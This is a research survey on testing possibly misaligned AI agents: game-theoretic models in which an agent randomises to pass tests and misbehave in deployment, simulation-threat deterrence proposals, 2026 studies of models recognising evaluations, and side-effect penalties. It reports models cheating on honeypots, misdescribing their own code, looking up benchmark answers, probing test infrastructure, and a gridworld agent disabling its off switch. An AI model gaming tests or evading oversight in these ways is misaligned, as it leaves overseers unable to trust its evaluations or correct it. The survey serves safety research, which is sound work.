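The developer runs N tests that look exactly like the real task and uses the results to decide whether to deploy. If the agent knew which episodes were tests, it would behave well in every test whatever its aims, and she would learn nothing. So she also keeps it from remembering other episodes, either by resetting it to a saved state or by running identical copies in parallel. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) lists testing AI agents as one of its uses. The agent knows the rules of the game but not which episode it is in, so it can only choose a single probability p of taking the good action and use it in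 every episode.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that an agent with imperfect recall may need to randomise, whereas one that remembers everything never strictly needs to. Here, a misaligned agent that always behaves well gets a payoff of −1 because it is deployed and does what it dislikes, while one that always behaves badly gets 0 because it never leaves testing. Randomising between good and bad behaviour can give the agent a higher payoff than either.

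Suppose the developer deploys only after N good results out of N. The agent passes with probability p^N, and then gets −1 with probability p and R with probability 1 − p. It therefore expects

p^N × [R − (R + 1)p]

Setting the derivative to zero gives N × R × p^(N−1) = (N + 1) × (R + 1) × p^N, so its best reply is

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Deployment is worth nothing to the misaligned agent at p = R/(R + 1), so p never exceeds this limit. The factor N/(N + 1) keeps p below the limit, but the gap shrinks as the number of tests, N, grows. More tests therefore make the agent more careful, but they also give it more opportunities to fail. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first, so the chance of passing every test falls as N rises.

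| Tests | R = 0.5: good behaviour | R = 0.5: passes every test | R = 9: good behaviour | R = 9: passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.5 in a million | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 33% | practically never | 88% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 33% | practically never | 89% | 0.001% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish two benefits, screening and disciplining. Screening means the tests expose misaligned agents before deployment, and disciplining means a misaligned agent that gets through still behaves well much of the time. With R = 9 and ten tests, the 13 per cent of misaligned agents that get through do what the developer wants 82 per cent of the time.

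*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real jobs. If it is misaligned, it wants to plant security flaws, but it is indifferent between writing secure code and not being deployed. This harsh assumption makes it easier to catch. If it planted flaws in a fixed 1 per cent of its work, it would pass every test less than once in 20,000 attempts. A strategic assistant would take the tests into account and plant flaws in about one job in 1,000, the best rate for its purposes. It would then get through testing 37 per cent of the time and go on to plant about ten flaws. If the number of tests doubled, the assistant would halve its rate and plant half as many flaws, but the chance of catching it would stay at about 63 per cent.

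A still milder agent, which benefits from deployment even when it behaves well, will behave perfectly if there are enough tests. If good behaviour in deployment is worth 1 to it and bad behaviour 10, nine tests are enough. The developer never finds out that this agent is misaligned, but it keeps behaving well as long as it can't tell when the tests are over.

These results avoid an old dispute about what an agent with erased memory should believe. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, philosophers disagree about whether someone who may wake several times without remembering earlier awakenings should count each one as a separate possibility. The λ/k threshold is based on the assumption that the agent counts this way. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the agent's choice in each episode matches the best plan it could have made beforehand, and point out that this assumption is compatible with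 more than one way of forming beliefs.

### Promises the developer may not keep

The developer can sometimes do better than deploying only after a perfect record. She breaks even by deploying an agent that behaves well with probability 1/(G + 1), and a misaligned agent is willing to behave well with probability up to R/(R + 1). If R is at most 1/G, no level of good behaviour benefits both of them, and she can do no better than to screen out misaligned agents. If R is greater than 1/G, she can benefit from deploying a misaligned agent, provided she can make it behave well often enough.

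If R = 9, G = 1 and half of all agents are misaligned, a developer who could see each agent's aims and deployed only the aligned ones would get 0.5 on average. She can do better by running many tests and deploying every agent that reaches a pass mark just under 90 per cent. A misaligned agent then behaves just well enough to pass, and her average payoff approaches 0.9. The paper's first proposition is that, with enough tests, a developer who can commit to a rule can get as close as she likes to the best possible result in either case.

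The 90 per cent rule fails if the developer can't commit to it. If misaligned agents behave well 90 per cent of the time, they are worth deploying whatever the tests show, so she has no reason to reject one that scores too low. An agent that foresees this has no reason to behave well. The second proposition is that a developer who can't commit can still screen agents, but can't do better than the 0.5 she would get by deploying only aligned ones. In this example, two tests are enough to reach that figure. She deploys after two good results, and with probability 0.6 after a good result followed by a bad one. The misaligned agent then behaves well exactly half the time, so she breaks even by deploying it and has no reason to depart from her rule.

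Commitment matters much more if the agent keeps its memory. The developer can still make it unsure which episode is real by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, and she deploys if all the results so far are good. A misaligned agent gains nothing by waiting, because a later episode is no more likely to be the real one, and it might have to behave well in deployment while it waits. So it misbehaves in the first episode, which is a test 99 times out of 100. Chen and colleagues prove in their fourth proposition that random schemes can match everything that erasing memory achieves for a developer who can commit herself.

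One time in 100, however, the draw requires her to deploy an agent she has never tested, even though she knows that a misaligned one would misbehave immediately. With G at 1, deploying has an expected value of zero if half of all agents are misaligned, and a negative expected value if more are. She would rather run a test first. Changing the odds doesn't help, because any plan with a maximum number of tests has a last possible episode. The agent remembers how many episodes it has been through, so it knows that the last one is real, and if it is misaligned it misbehaves then. She learns nothing from its perfect record, since a misaligned agent would also have behaved well to get there. She will therefore deploy at that point only if she would have deployed without any tests.

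The fifth proposition generalises this argument. If the agent remembers and the developer can't commit herself, she never does better by testing than by deciding from her prior alone. In the example, deciding from her prior gets her 0, compared with 0.5 if she erases the agent's memory.

With erased memory, a company would break its promise by deploying an agent that fell slightly short of the standard. With a random number of tests, it would have to deploy an untested agent to keep its promise, and few companies would do that on the basis of a random number. Both schemes also depend on the agent not knowing which episode is real, unlike an audit chosen at random after the agent has acted.

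### When the agent can partly tell

Few tests perfectly replicate real situations, so Chen and colleagues also let the agent see a signal in each episode that gives some information about whether it is being tested. Their third proposition is that enough tests will still expose a misaligned agent almost surely, provided the signals have "full support in testing". This means that every signal the agent might see appears in tests with at least some fixed probability ε, whatever has happened before.

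In the proof, a misaligned agent must misbehave with probability 1/(R + 1) or more after at least one of the signals, because otherwise deployment would not be worth having. That signal recurs in tests, so each test catches the agent with probability at least ε/(R + 1). Even an agent that is usually right about its situation can still be caught, because whatever prompts it to misbehave will also occur in a test.

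The number of tests can become very large, though. For R = 9 and ε = 0.01, this argument guarantees a 99 per cent chance of exposure after about 4,600 tests. If ε is one in a million, the same guarantee requires about 46 million tests.

The paper's appendix works through a case in which the agent gets better at recognising tests. In each episode it gets a signal that reads "test" or "real". In the table, R = 9, the signal reads "real" in 90 per cent of deployments, and the developer insists on a perfect record. The table gives the probability that a misaligned agent passes every test when it chooses its best reply.

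| Share of tests in which the signal reads "test" | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 13% | 0.001% | practically never |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.0005% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each tenfold drop in the agent's error rate, such as from 1% to 0.1%, means the developer needs about ten times as many tests for the same result. The scheme continues to work because a few tests still look real to the agent.

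The scheme fails when deployment contains something that no test ever does. Suppose that with probability q the agent finds proof in deployment that it is there, and otherwise learns nothing. It could misbehave only after finding such proof. This policy is worth qR − (1 − q), which is positive if q is above 1/(R + 1). For R = 9, the scheme therefore stops working once the agent finds proof in more than 10 per cent of deployments. At q = 0.2, given enough tests, a misaligned agent passes all of them and then misbehaves in a fifth of deployments. Kovařík and colleagues note that running more tests would then make no difference.

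Proof that an episode is a test does much less damage. The agent behaves well in that test, but when it sees no such proof, it thinks it may be in deployment, which tempts it to misbehave in tests it can't identify. For R above 1 and a large number of tests, Chen and colleagues find that the developer does better if the imperfect signal in deployment becomes more accurate, because deployment is then worth more to the misaligned agent and it behaves better to get there. Designers should therefore worry less about tests that look artificial than about real situations that don't look like any test.

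Sharpening can break the full-support condition even if the tests don't change. A signal in this model is whatever the agent notices, and an agent with a better world model notices more. A stronger agent may be able to distinguish two situations that a weaker one can't, and one of those situations may occur only in deployment. Erasing the agent's memory of earlier episodes doesn't prevent this, because the agent keeps everything it learned in training.

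The developer must also recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that can serve its own aims in ways the evaluator can't detect. Such an agent never has a reason to comply fully. According to Chen and colleagues, a suitable task must be possible to simulate, have consequences only in deployment, and produce results that people can check. People can check a proof of a mathematical conjecture, but they may not be able to check the results of a long-term business plan. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks are often the hardest to simulate and check.

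### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it is hopeless to keep a very capable agent unsure whether it is still in training. Reality differs from any environment people could build for it, in ways they can't feasibly hide, and each new way the agent combines what it knows gives it another chance to discover the truth. The designers could keep it uncertain only by tampering with its thinking to falsify the results of its checks. For the doubt to persist in the real world, the agent would have to know that they did this, which would give it a reason to stop them. Soares adds that anyone who understood a mind well enough to deceive it so thoroughly could instead build an agent with good aims, which would not need deceiving.

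Soares's objection is a strong argument against a scheme that needs the agent to be fooled, but Chen and colleagues don't need that. Their agent can be right about its situation 99.9 per cent of the time, as long as whatever convinces it in deployment also turns up occasionally in tests. The objection therefore defeats their theorem only if deployment contains evidence that tests never do, or that appears in them so rarely that nobody could run enough tests.

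Whether deterrence works probably depends on the task. For a short, self-contained job such as reviewing a file of code, the developer can restrict what the agent sees in deployment to the kind of material that also appears in tests, as Kovařík and colleagues mention. In a long task in the open world, evidence multiplies. If an agent comes across twenty independent clues, each twice as likely in reality as in a test, λ is about a million. With k = 10, deterrence then requires about 100,000 tests for every real task, and with forty clues it requires about 100 billion. Soares is very likely right about the kind of agent he has in mind, which can transform the world.

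More capable AI will help developers build realistic tests, but it will also be better at recognising them. Kovařík and colleagues say that nobody knows which ability will grow faster, and that the evidence that testing must eventually fail is far from conclusive. Some current models already recognise certain tests. Designers could try to remove an agent's knowledge of tests altogether. This might preserve screening but not deterrence, because an agent that doesn't know about tests has no reason to fear them.

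### Deterrence by simulations that nobody has run yet

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a deterrent that requires no present-day tests. He publicly promised that if people ever built a friendly superintelligence, he would ask it to simulate the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, up to the point where that AI was about to destroy humanity. The friendly AI would switch off any copy that went on to attack and let any copy that spared people carry out its goals. A real rogue AI that had read this promise could not be sure it wasn't one of the copies. Nelson gave the plan only a low chance of success.

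In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) lists reasons why a rogue AI might not believe the promise: people may never build a friendly AI, Nelson may have no say over it, and the friendly AI may be unable to model the rogue one. Turchin's own version, addressed to the AI, suggests that it is inside nested simulations with an unknown number of levels, so it would learn nothing about the next level by escaping one. Sparing humanity would take perhaps a millionth of the AI's resources, which Turchin considers a reasonable amount to give up for protection in case someone is watching.

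One objection to these threats is that the AI, before it learns anything about the outside world, could rewrite itself to ignore all threats from simulators, who would then gain nothing by making them. But this is a gamble if the simulators might carry out the threat anyway. Suppose the AI will achieve its goal with probability 0.99 if it takes over the planet and 0.95 if it spares people, but zero if it is in a simulation and tries to take over. Ignoring the threat is then worthwhile only if the AI is more than 96 per cent sure that it isn't in a simulation. Each side would like to commit itself first, and it isn't clear which of them counts as first when one is simulating the other.

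*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) avoids this contest by offering a reward. Civilisations that succeed in building aligned AI would later simulate many young AIs that have just taken over a planet like Earth. A simulated AI that left the humans alone would receive ten real planets, and one that didn't could expect at most a server to run on. By sparing Earth, an AI that values all planets equally would give up one planet if its situation is real and gain ten if it is simulated, so it should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above 1 in 11. This is the λ/k threshold again, with k = 10. An AI that ignores threats would not have a reason to refuse this offer on those grounds.

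The proposal also addresses sharpening. Matolcsi accepts that present-day humans could not fool a superintelligence, and that even an AI facing much better future simulations would become more and more confident that its world was real. To earn the reward, the AI must therefore rewrite itself so that it can never harm the humans, and do so before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that investigates first forfeits the planets, so Good's theorem doesn't apply. If the AI takes the deal, its restraint will outlast the uncertainty that produced it, unlike deference in the off-switch game. For the proposal to work, the AI must be able to bind itself permanently and must be persuaded by the argument during the short period in which it applies.

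Soares had already argued against several weaker versions in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, and doubts that whoever runs such simulations would reward kindness to humans in particular. He also asks how much humanity would have to offer. If humanity succeeds with probability s, an AI that values all planets equally will accept the deal only if each successful civilisation hands over more than (1 − s)/s planets in total, however many simulations it spreads them over. At s = 10 per cent this is nine planets, and at one in a million it is about a million. Soares argues that if success would take 75 lucky coin flips, the survivors could hardly get back a single star in exchange for everything they owned. Matolcsi replies that humanity's chances are much higher than that, and that an AI with limited aims, such as its own survival, would accept much less.

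The deterrent also works only if the agent lets imagined simulators influence its actions, which is a dangerous trait. In a dialogue in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, an oracle built to answer questions becomes convinced that it is in a simulation whose makers want to influence its answers, and it dismisses the farmer it is talking to as someone who doesn't exist. An AI that would spare humanity to please its simulators could also harm humanity if it came to believe in different simulators who wanted that. Turchin replies that an AI unsure what its simulators want should spare people, because killing them is irreversible and sparing them leaves every option open, but this is persuasive only while the AI is unsure.

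In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes removing the doubt by giving AI systems a fixed worldview called "Simulation Theology". In this worldview, the universe is a simulation that exists to train humanity, and its creator will shut down both the simulation and the AI if the AI harms people. The proposal is modelled on religious belief, which Habdank says restrains some people with psychopathic traits even when nobody is watching. Habdank offers the idea as a hypothesis to test. But a system that learns from evidence would treat the doctrine as one more claim about the world, and the designers would have to stop it from examining that claim as carefully as it examines others.

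## How often current models recognise tests, and whether it changes what they do

Deterrence by testing assumes that an agent cannot reliably tell tests from real tasks, and that its doubt makes it hold back. Researchers can check both assumptions against current language models. Much of their work in 2026 concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. They have learned less about how this recognition affects behaviour. A model may recognise a test and behave no differently, or it may behave differently in tests and in real use without recognising the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that sets up a company's security in a realistic test and believes the job is real. Its behaviour may still be a poor guide to what it will do in an actual job if the test did not represent that job well.

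### How often models notice a test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported an early sign of the trend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put test awareness at 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 per cent for some experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well.

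In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published results for models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. It used a test developed by Anthropic that places a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months the Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. The laboratory attributed the rise to a general improvement in the models' abilities. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that several of the Chinese models changed their behaviour when they detected a test, but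 Kimi's 60 per cent measures only awareness.

These scores come from one rather dramatic kind of test, and a model that recognises it may not recognise a test that resembles routine office work. Even similar scenarios can give very different results. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 conference paper, surveyed a range of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that most almost never said they were in a test. Removing one type of instruction from the prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. A recognition rate therefore depends on the test and the prompt as well as the model, so the figures of 20.6, 60 and 80 per cent are not points on a single trend.

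Counting how often models mention being tested can also miss many cases in which they recognise a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case in which Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it knew about a test but showed no sign of this in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked for signs of awareness inside the model as well. The company describes the method in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on how it tested a model. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the relevant parts. An investigator with interpretability tools, which turn some of a model's internal activity into readable form, goes through each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge model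 then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The internal readouts show no awareness of a test |
| 2 to 5 | The evidence is weak, or the model is aware but nothing it does is connected to this |
| 6 to 10 | The readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action |

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43 per cent of its transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

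If Mythos 5.2 recognised a test but didn't act on that, the transcript would score 5 at most and wouldn't count towards the 43 per cent. The model may therefore have recognised many more tests than the figure suggests. The rise from 36 to 43 per cent could mean that the newer model notices more tests, or that it notices about as many but more often acts on what it notices.

The figure also doesn't measure how awareness affected the model's choices. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 audits, and awareness affects its choices in 43 of them. If it behaved well in five of those 43 only because it didn't think the situation was real, its true rate of misbehaviour is 7 per cent, more than three times what the audit found. If awareness only made it more hesitant,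 the audit's rate may be about right, or even too high.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

One way to measure the effect is to change only what a model believes about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, using a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave.

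| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence cut cheating by about four-fifths in the newer model but hardly changed it in the older one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model that reacted strongly therefore also has the highest score in Anthropic's audits.

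This is better evidence of an effect than the audit scores, because the runs differed only in the added sentence, but there is little of it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers only one environment because such experiments are expensive. The added sentence was also the "most telling" of the changes peralice had tried in an earlier post, and results chosen this way often look weaker when repeated across many tasks. After a reader's comment, peralice replaced the post's original title, which had called the model "very, very paranoid".

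The same post has some less tidy observations that point the same way. On peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average and almost never in most environments, while Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated about 30 per cent of the time. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. Some of the runs marked as cheating looked like grader mistakes, but Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws. On this evidence, peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, so its good record on honeypots may partly reflect an ability to recognise them. However, a single ordinary task is weak evidence for that comparison.

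OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with results that seem at first to conflict with peralice's. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide how to respond. It compared how often six models succeeded in safety tests with how often they succeeded in comparable decisions in production, meaning real use.

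All six models succeeded less often in the tests. An agent that behaved well only when it suspected a test would show the opposite pattern, so the comparison gives no sign that these models behaved better because they suspected one. It doesn't rule out a model that behaves well almost everywhere and waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave, since a few such cases would hardly affect an average.

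Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models did worse in tests because they misjudged what the tests were for. A model might mistake a test of whether it respects a restriction for a test of whether it can get round one. The performance gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. To check this explanation, Hsu and Arnesen changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

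This experiment shows that beliefs about a test's objective can change the results, but not that they account for the whole gap between tests and production. Tests never match real situations exactly, and some of the gap may come from differences the models never noticed, as in the example of the company's security.

The two studies may be less at odds than they look. In the added sentence, peralice announced a test and also stated that the benchmark measures behaviour. A model that had assumed only its score mattered would learn from this that someone was interested in how it got the score. On this reading, Fable 5.2 cheated less mainly because it had learned the objective, which is the kind of information that made a difference in OpenAI's study. Running the honeypot again with a sentence that mentions only a benchmark would help settle this. The content of the sentence can't be the whole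 explanation, though, since Fable 5.1 read the same words and kept cheating.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, another 2026 conference paper, also suggests that models respond to what they think a test is for. It sorted the remarks about testing in the chain of thought of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Some remarks treated the prompt as a test of the model's ability to follow instructions, and others as a test of its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. The gap alone doesn't prove that the remark caused the compliance, because a model already inclined to comply might be more likely to describe the prompt as a test of following instructions. But it does show why a single rate of "awareness" is hard to interpret, since two models could recognise the same share of tests and react in opposite ways.

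Recognising a test can also lead a model to cheat. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports cases in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and then obtained the answers. In safety tests, recognition seems more often to improve behaviour. Hobbhahn says covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and decreases when they induce it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, conclude that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests based on observed behaviour.

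OpenAI returned to the problem on 3 December 2026 in *How we measure alignment*, which discusses evaluation awareness as a limit on what its fixed tests can establish. It also describes other methods: monitoring models during training and internal use, simulating deployment, and adversarial auditing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Monitoring real use removes the need to imitate it convincingly, but it finds misbehaviour only after a model has had the chance to do damage.

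### Recognising a test and recognising the real thing

When models are better at recognising tests, it is harder to learn how they behave in real use. This does less harm to deterrence, which depends on how sure a model can be that a task is real.

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of its tests and never mistakes a real task for a test. A situation that arouses no suspicion is then five times as likely to occur in a real task as in a test. If being caught is ten times as bad for the model as success is good, the operators need only slightly more than one test for every two real tasks to deter it. If the model recognises 99 per cent of its tests, they need more than ten tests for every real task, which is expensive but perhaps feasible for short tasks. So even the highest rates that Neo Research found would not by themselves prevent deterrence.

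The greater danger is still evidence that appears only in real use, and the 2026 figures give almost no information about how often models find it. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, say that nobody has rigorously measured this "deployment awareness", partly because trying to measure it makes it unclear whether the model is in a test, in deployment or in both. One partial measure would be how often a model treats real tasks as tests. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in a large share of its ordinary work, its suspicion in audits would be much weaker evidence of where it was, and deterrence would be easier.

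### Whether models weigh the penalty

The theory also assumes that an agent compares what it could gain by misbehaving with what it would lose if caught. The sentence in peralice's experiment mentioned no penalty. Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it expected to be retrained or shut down if caught. It may equally have learned in training that tests call for good behaviour, or have taken the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted. Any of these would lower the cheating rate.

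To find out whether a model calculates as the theory says or acts on habit or a hint, an experimenter could vary the stated probability that the task is a test and the penalty for cheating, while keeping the reward for success the same. A model that calculates would cheat when the penalty was small or a test was unlikely, and stop once the expected loss exceeded the expected gain. A model acting on habit or a hint would have no particular reason to change its behaviour at that point.

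The closest thing to a test of stated penalties is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. The mildest prompt did not mention cheating, and 37.1 per cent of the passes under it involved cheating. The next told the models to solve the challenge legitimately. The strictest listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the mildest prompt to 8.5 per cent under the strictest.

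We would expect a drop of that size if the penalty deterred cheating, but the strictest prompt added the list of forbidden methods along with the penalty, so the models may have been following clearer instructions. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, and in four the prompt appeared to increase cheating. Each model had only 23 tasks under each prompt, so one or two extra cases would be enough to produce an apparent increase, and some of these increases may be due to chance.

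There is some evidence that models think about what happens to them after a test. Brazilek and Ornament mention GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that sometimes reasons about how its answers might affect its later training. A model has to make that connection before the prospect of retraining can deter it. But this reasoning alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would behave any better if the consequences of being caught were worse.

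## Keeping options open while values are unknown

An agent that does not know what will matter later has a reason to avoid actions it cannot undo. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out how strong this reason is. Several proposals for limiting the damage done by AI agents rest on a similar idea.

### The forest

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the choice to develop land when its value as wilderness is uncertain, development is permanent, and waiting may bring better information. It shows that the chance to learn gives preservation an extra value, called option value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

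Suppose that clearing a forest now is worth 10. Preserving it will turn out to be worth 30 with probability p, and nothing otherwise. An owner who has to decide once and for all compares 10 with 30p, so she clears the forest unless p is above 1/3. Now suppose she can wait, find out which it is, and still clear the forest afterwards, although clearing will then be worth only 8. Waiting is worth

30p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 22p

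which is more than 10 when p is above 1/11. Between 1/11 and 1/3, she spares the forest only because she expects to learn something.

| Probability that the forest is valuable | Best final decision today | Waiting and learning | Advantage of waiting | Value of what she learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 1/20 | 10 | 9.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1/11 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 10 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
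| 1/3 | 10 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 22.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning. Economists call the difference the quasi-option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes it as the value of learning conditional on preserving the forest. Compared with clearing later, keeping the forest gains 22 with probability p and loses 8 otherwise, so the information is worth the smaller of the two expected amounts, 22p and 8(1 − p). The robot's incentive to defer to a rational human in the off-switch game is the same kind of quantity, since it was the smaller of the robot's expected gain and its expected loss.

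This motive therefore weakens in the same way. The value of the information falls towards zero as p does. Because waiting also loses 2 if the forest proves worthless, the owner clears the forest while there is still a 9 per cent chance that it is worth three times what she gets for clearing it. The motive also vanishes as p approaches 1, but then she keeps the forest anyway. If she becomes confident that a valuable forest is worthless, she destroys it and may never find out that she was wrong.

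The result does not hold for every irreversible decision. If the owner can clear any fraction of the forest, expecting to learn more later may not lead her to clear less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

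Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses a menu today and a dish from it later. If she knows what she will want, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best dish. If she strictly prefers a menu with both fish and meat to a menu with either alone, she cannot be valuing menus that way. Kreps showed that, under certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued a menu at

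Σₛ P(s) × max u(x, s)

Here s ranges over the tastes she might turn out to have, and the maximum is over the dishes x on the menu. But someone who knows what she will order and likes long menus could make the same choices between menus today. Their choices would differ only as the meal approached, when the unsure diner, unlike the other, would lose interest in the extra dishes.

### Three penalties for lasting damage

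A robot whose only goal is to carry a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Designers could penalise breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. Three related proposals instead penalise the loss of options in general.

The first was relative reachability. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the robot receives its task reward minus β times the penalty

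d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

S is the set of all states the world could be in, c is the current state, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. It is 1 if x and s are the same state, smaller the longer it takes to get from x to s, and 0 if the robot can't reach s from x.

Suppose the only things that can change are three vases, each whole or broken, and travel time doesn't matter. There are eight possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking two raises the penalty to 3/4, and breaking all three raises it to 7/8. An older method penalised a robot for being unable to return to its starting state, so the penalty was 1 in all three cases, and a robot that had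 to break one vase had no reason to spare the others.

Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. In one, a robot had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Neither move allowed a return to the exact starting state, so robots with the older penalty took the shorter route, while those with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

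The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, restoring the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems but has its own flaw. If the robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car never counts as damage.

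Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward the designers wrote down. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, and one of the five gridworld tests by Turner and colleagues shows why. In that test, the agent could disable its off switch before the switch ended the episode. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, because staying on increases what an agent can achieve. An agent using relative reachability also disabled it. The full version left the switch alone and passed the other four tests. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough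 in the test with the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others.

The third proposal rewards the agent for staying able to do whatever job comes next. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add to the task reward

β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

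F(i) is the probability of future task i, Vᵢ(s) is how quickly the agent could complete it from state s, and D(s) gives the sum its full weight only when the current task ends. The sum has the same form as Kreps's formula, with states as menus and tasks as tastes. Used alone, it again makes the agent seize the sushi, since a future task might require the sushi. To prevent this, the agent gets credit for a task only if an agent starting from the do-nothing baseline could also complete it. When actions have predictable results, this rule creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

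| Extra reward | Takes the diner's sushi | Breaks the vase | Corners the box | Traps boxes while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
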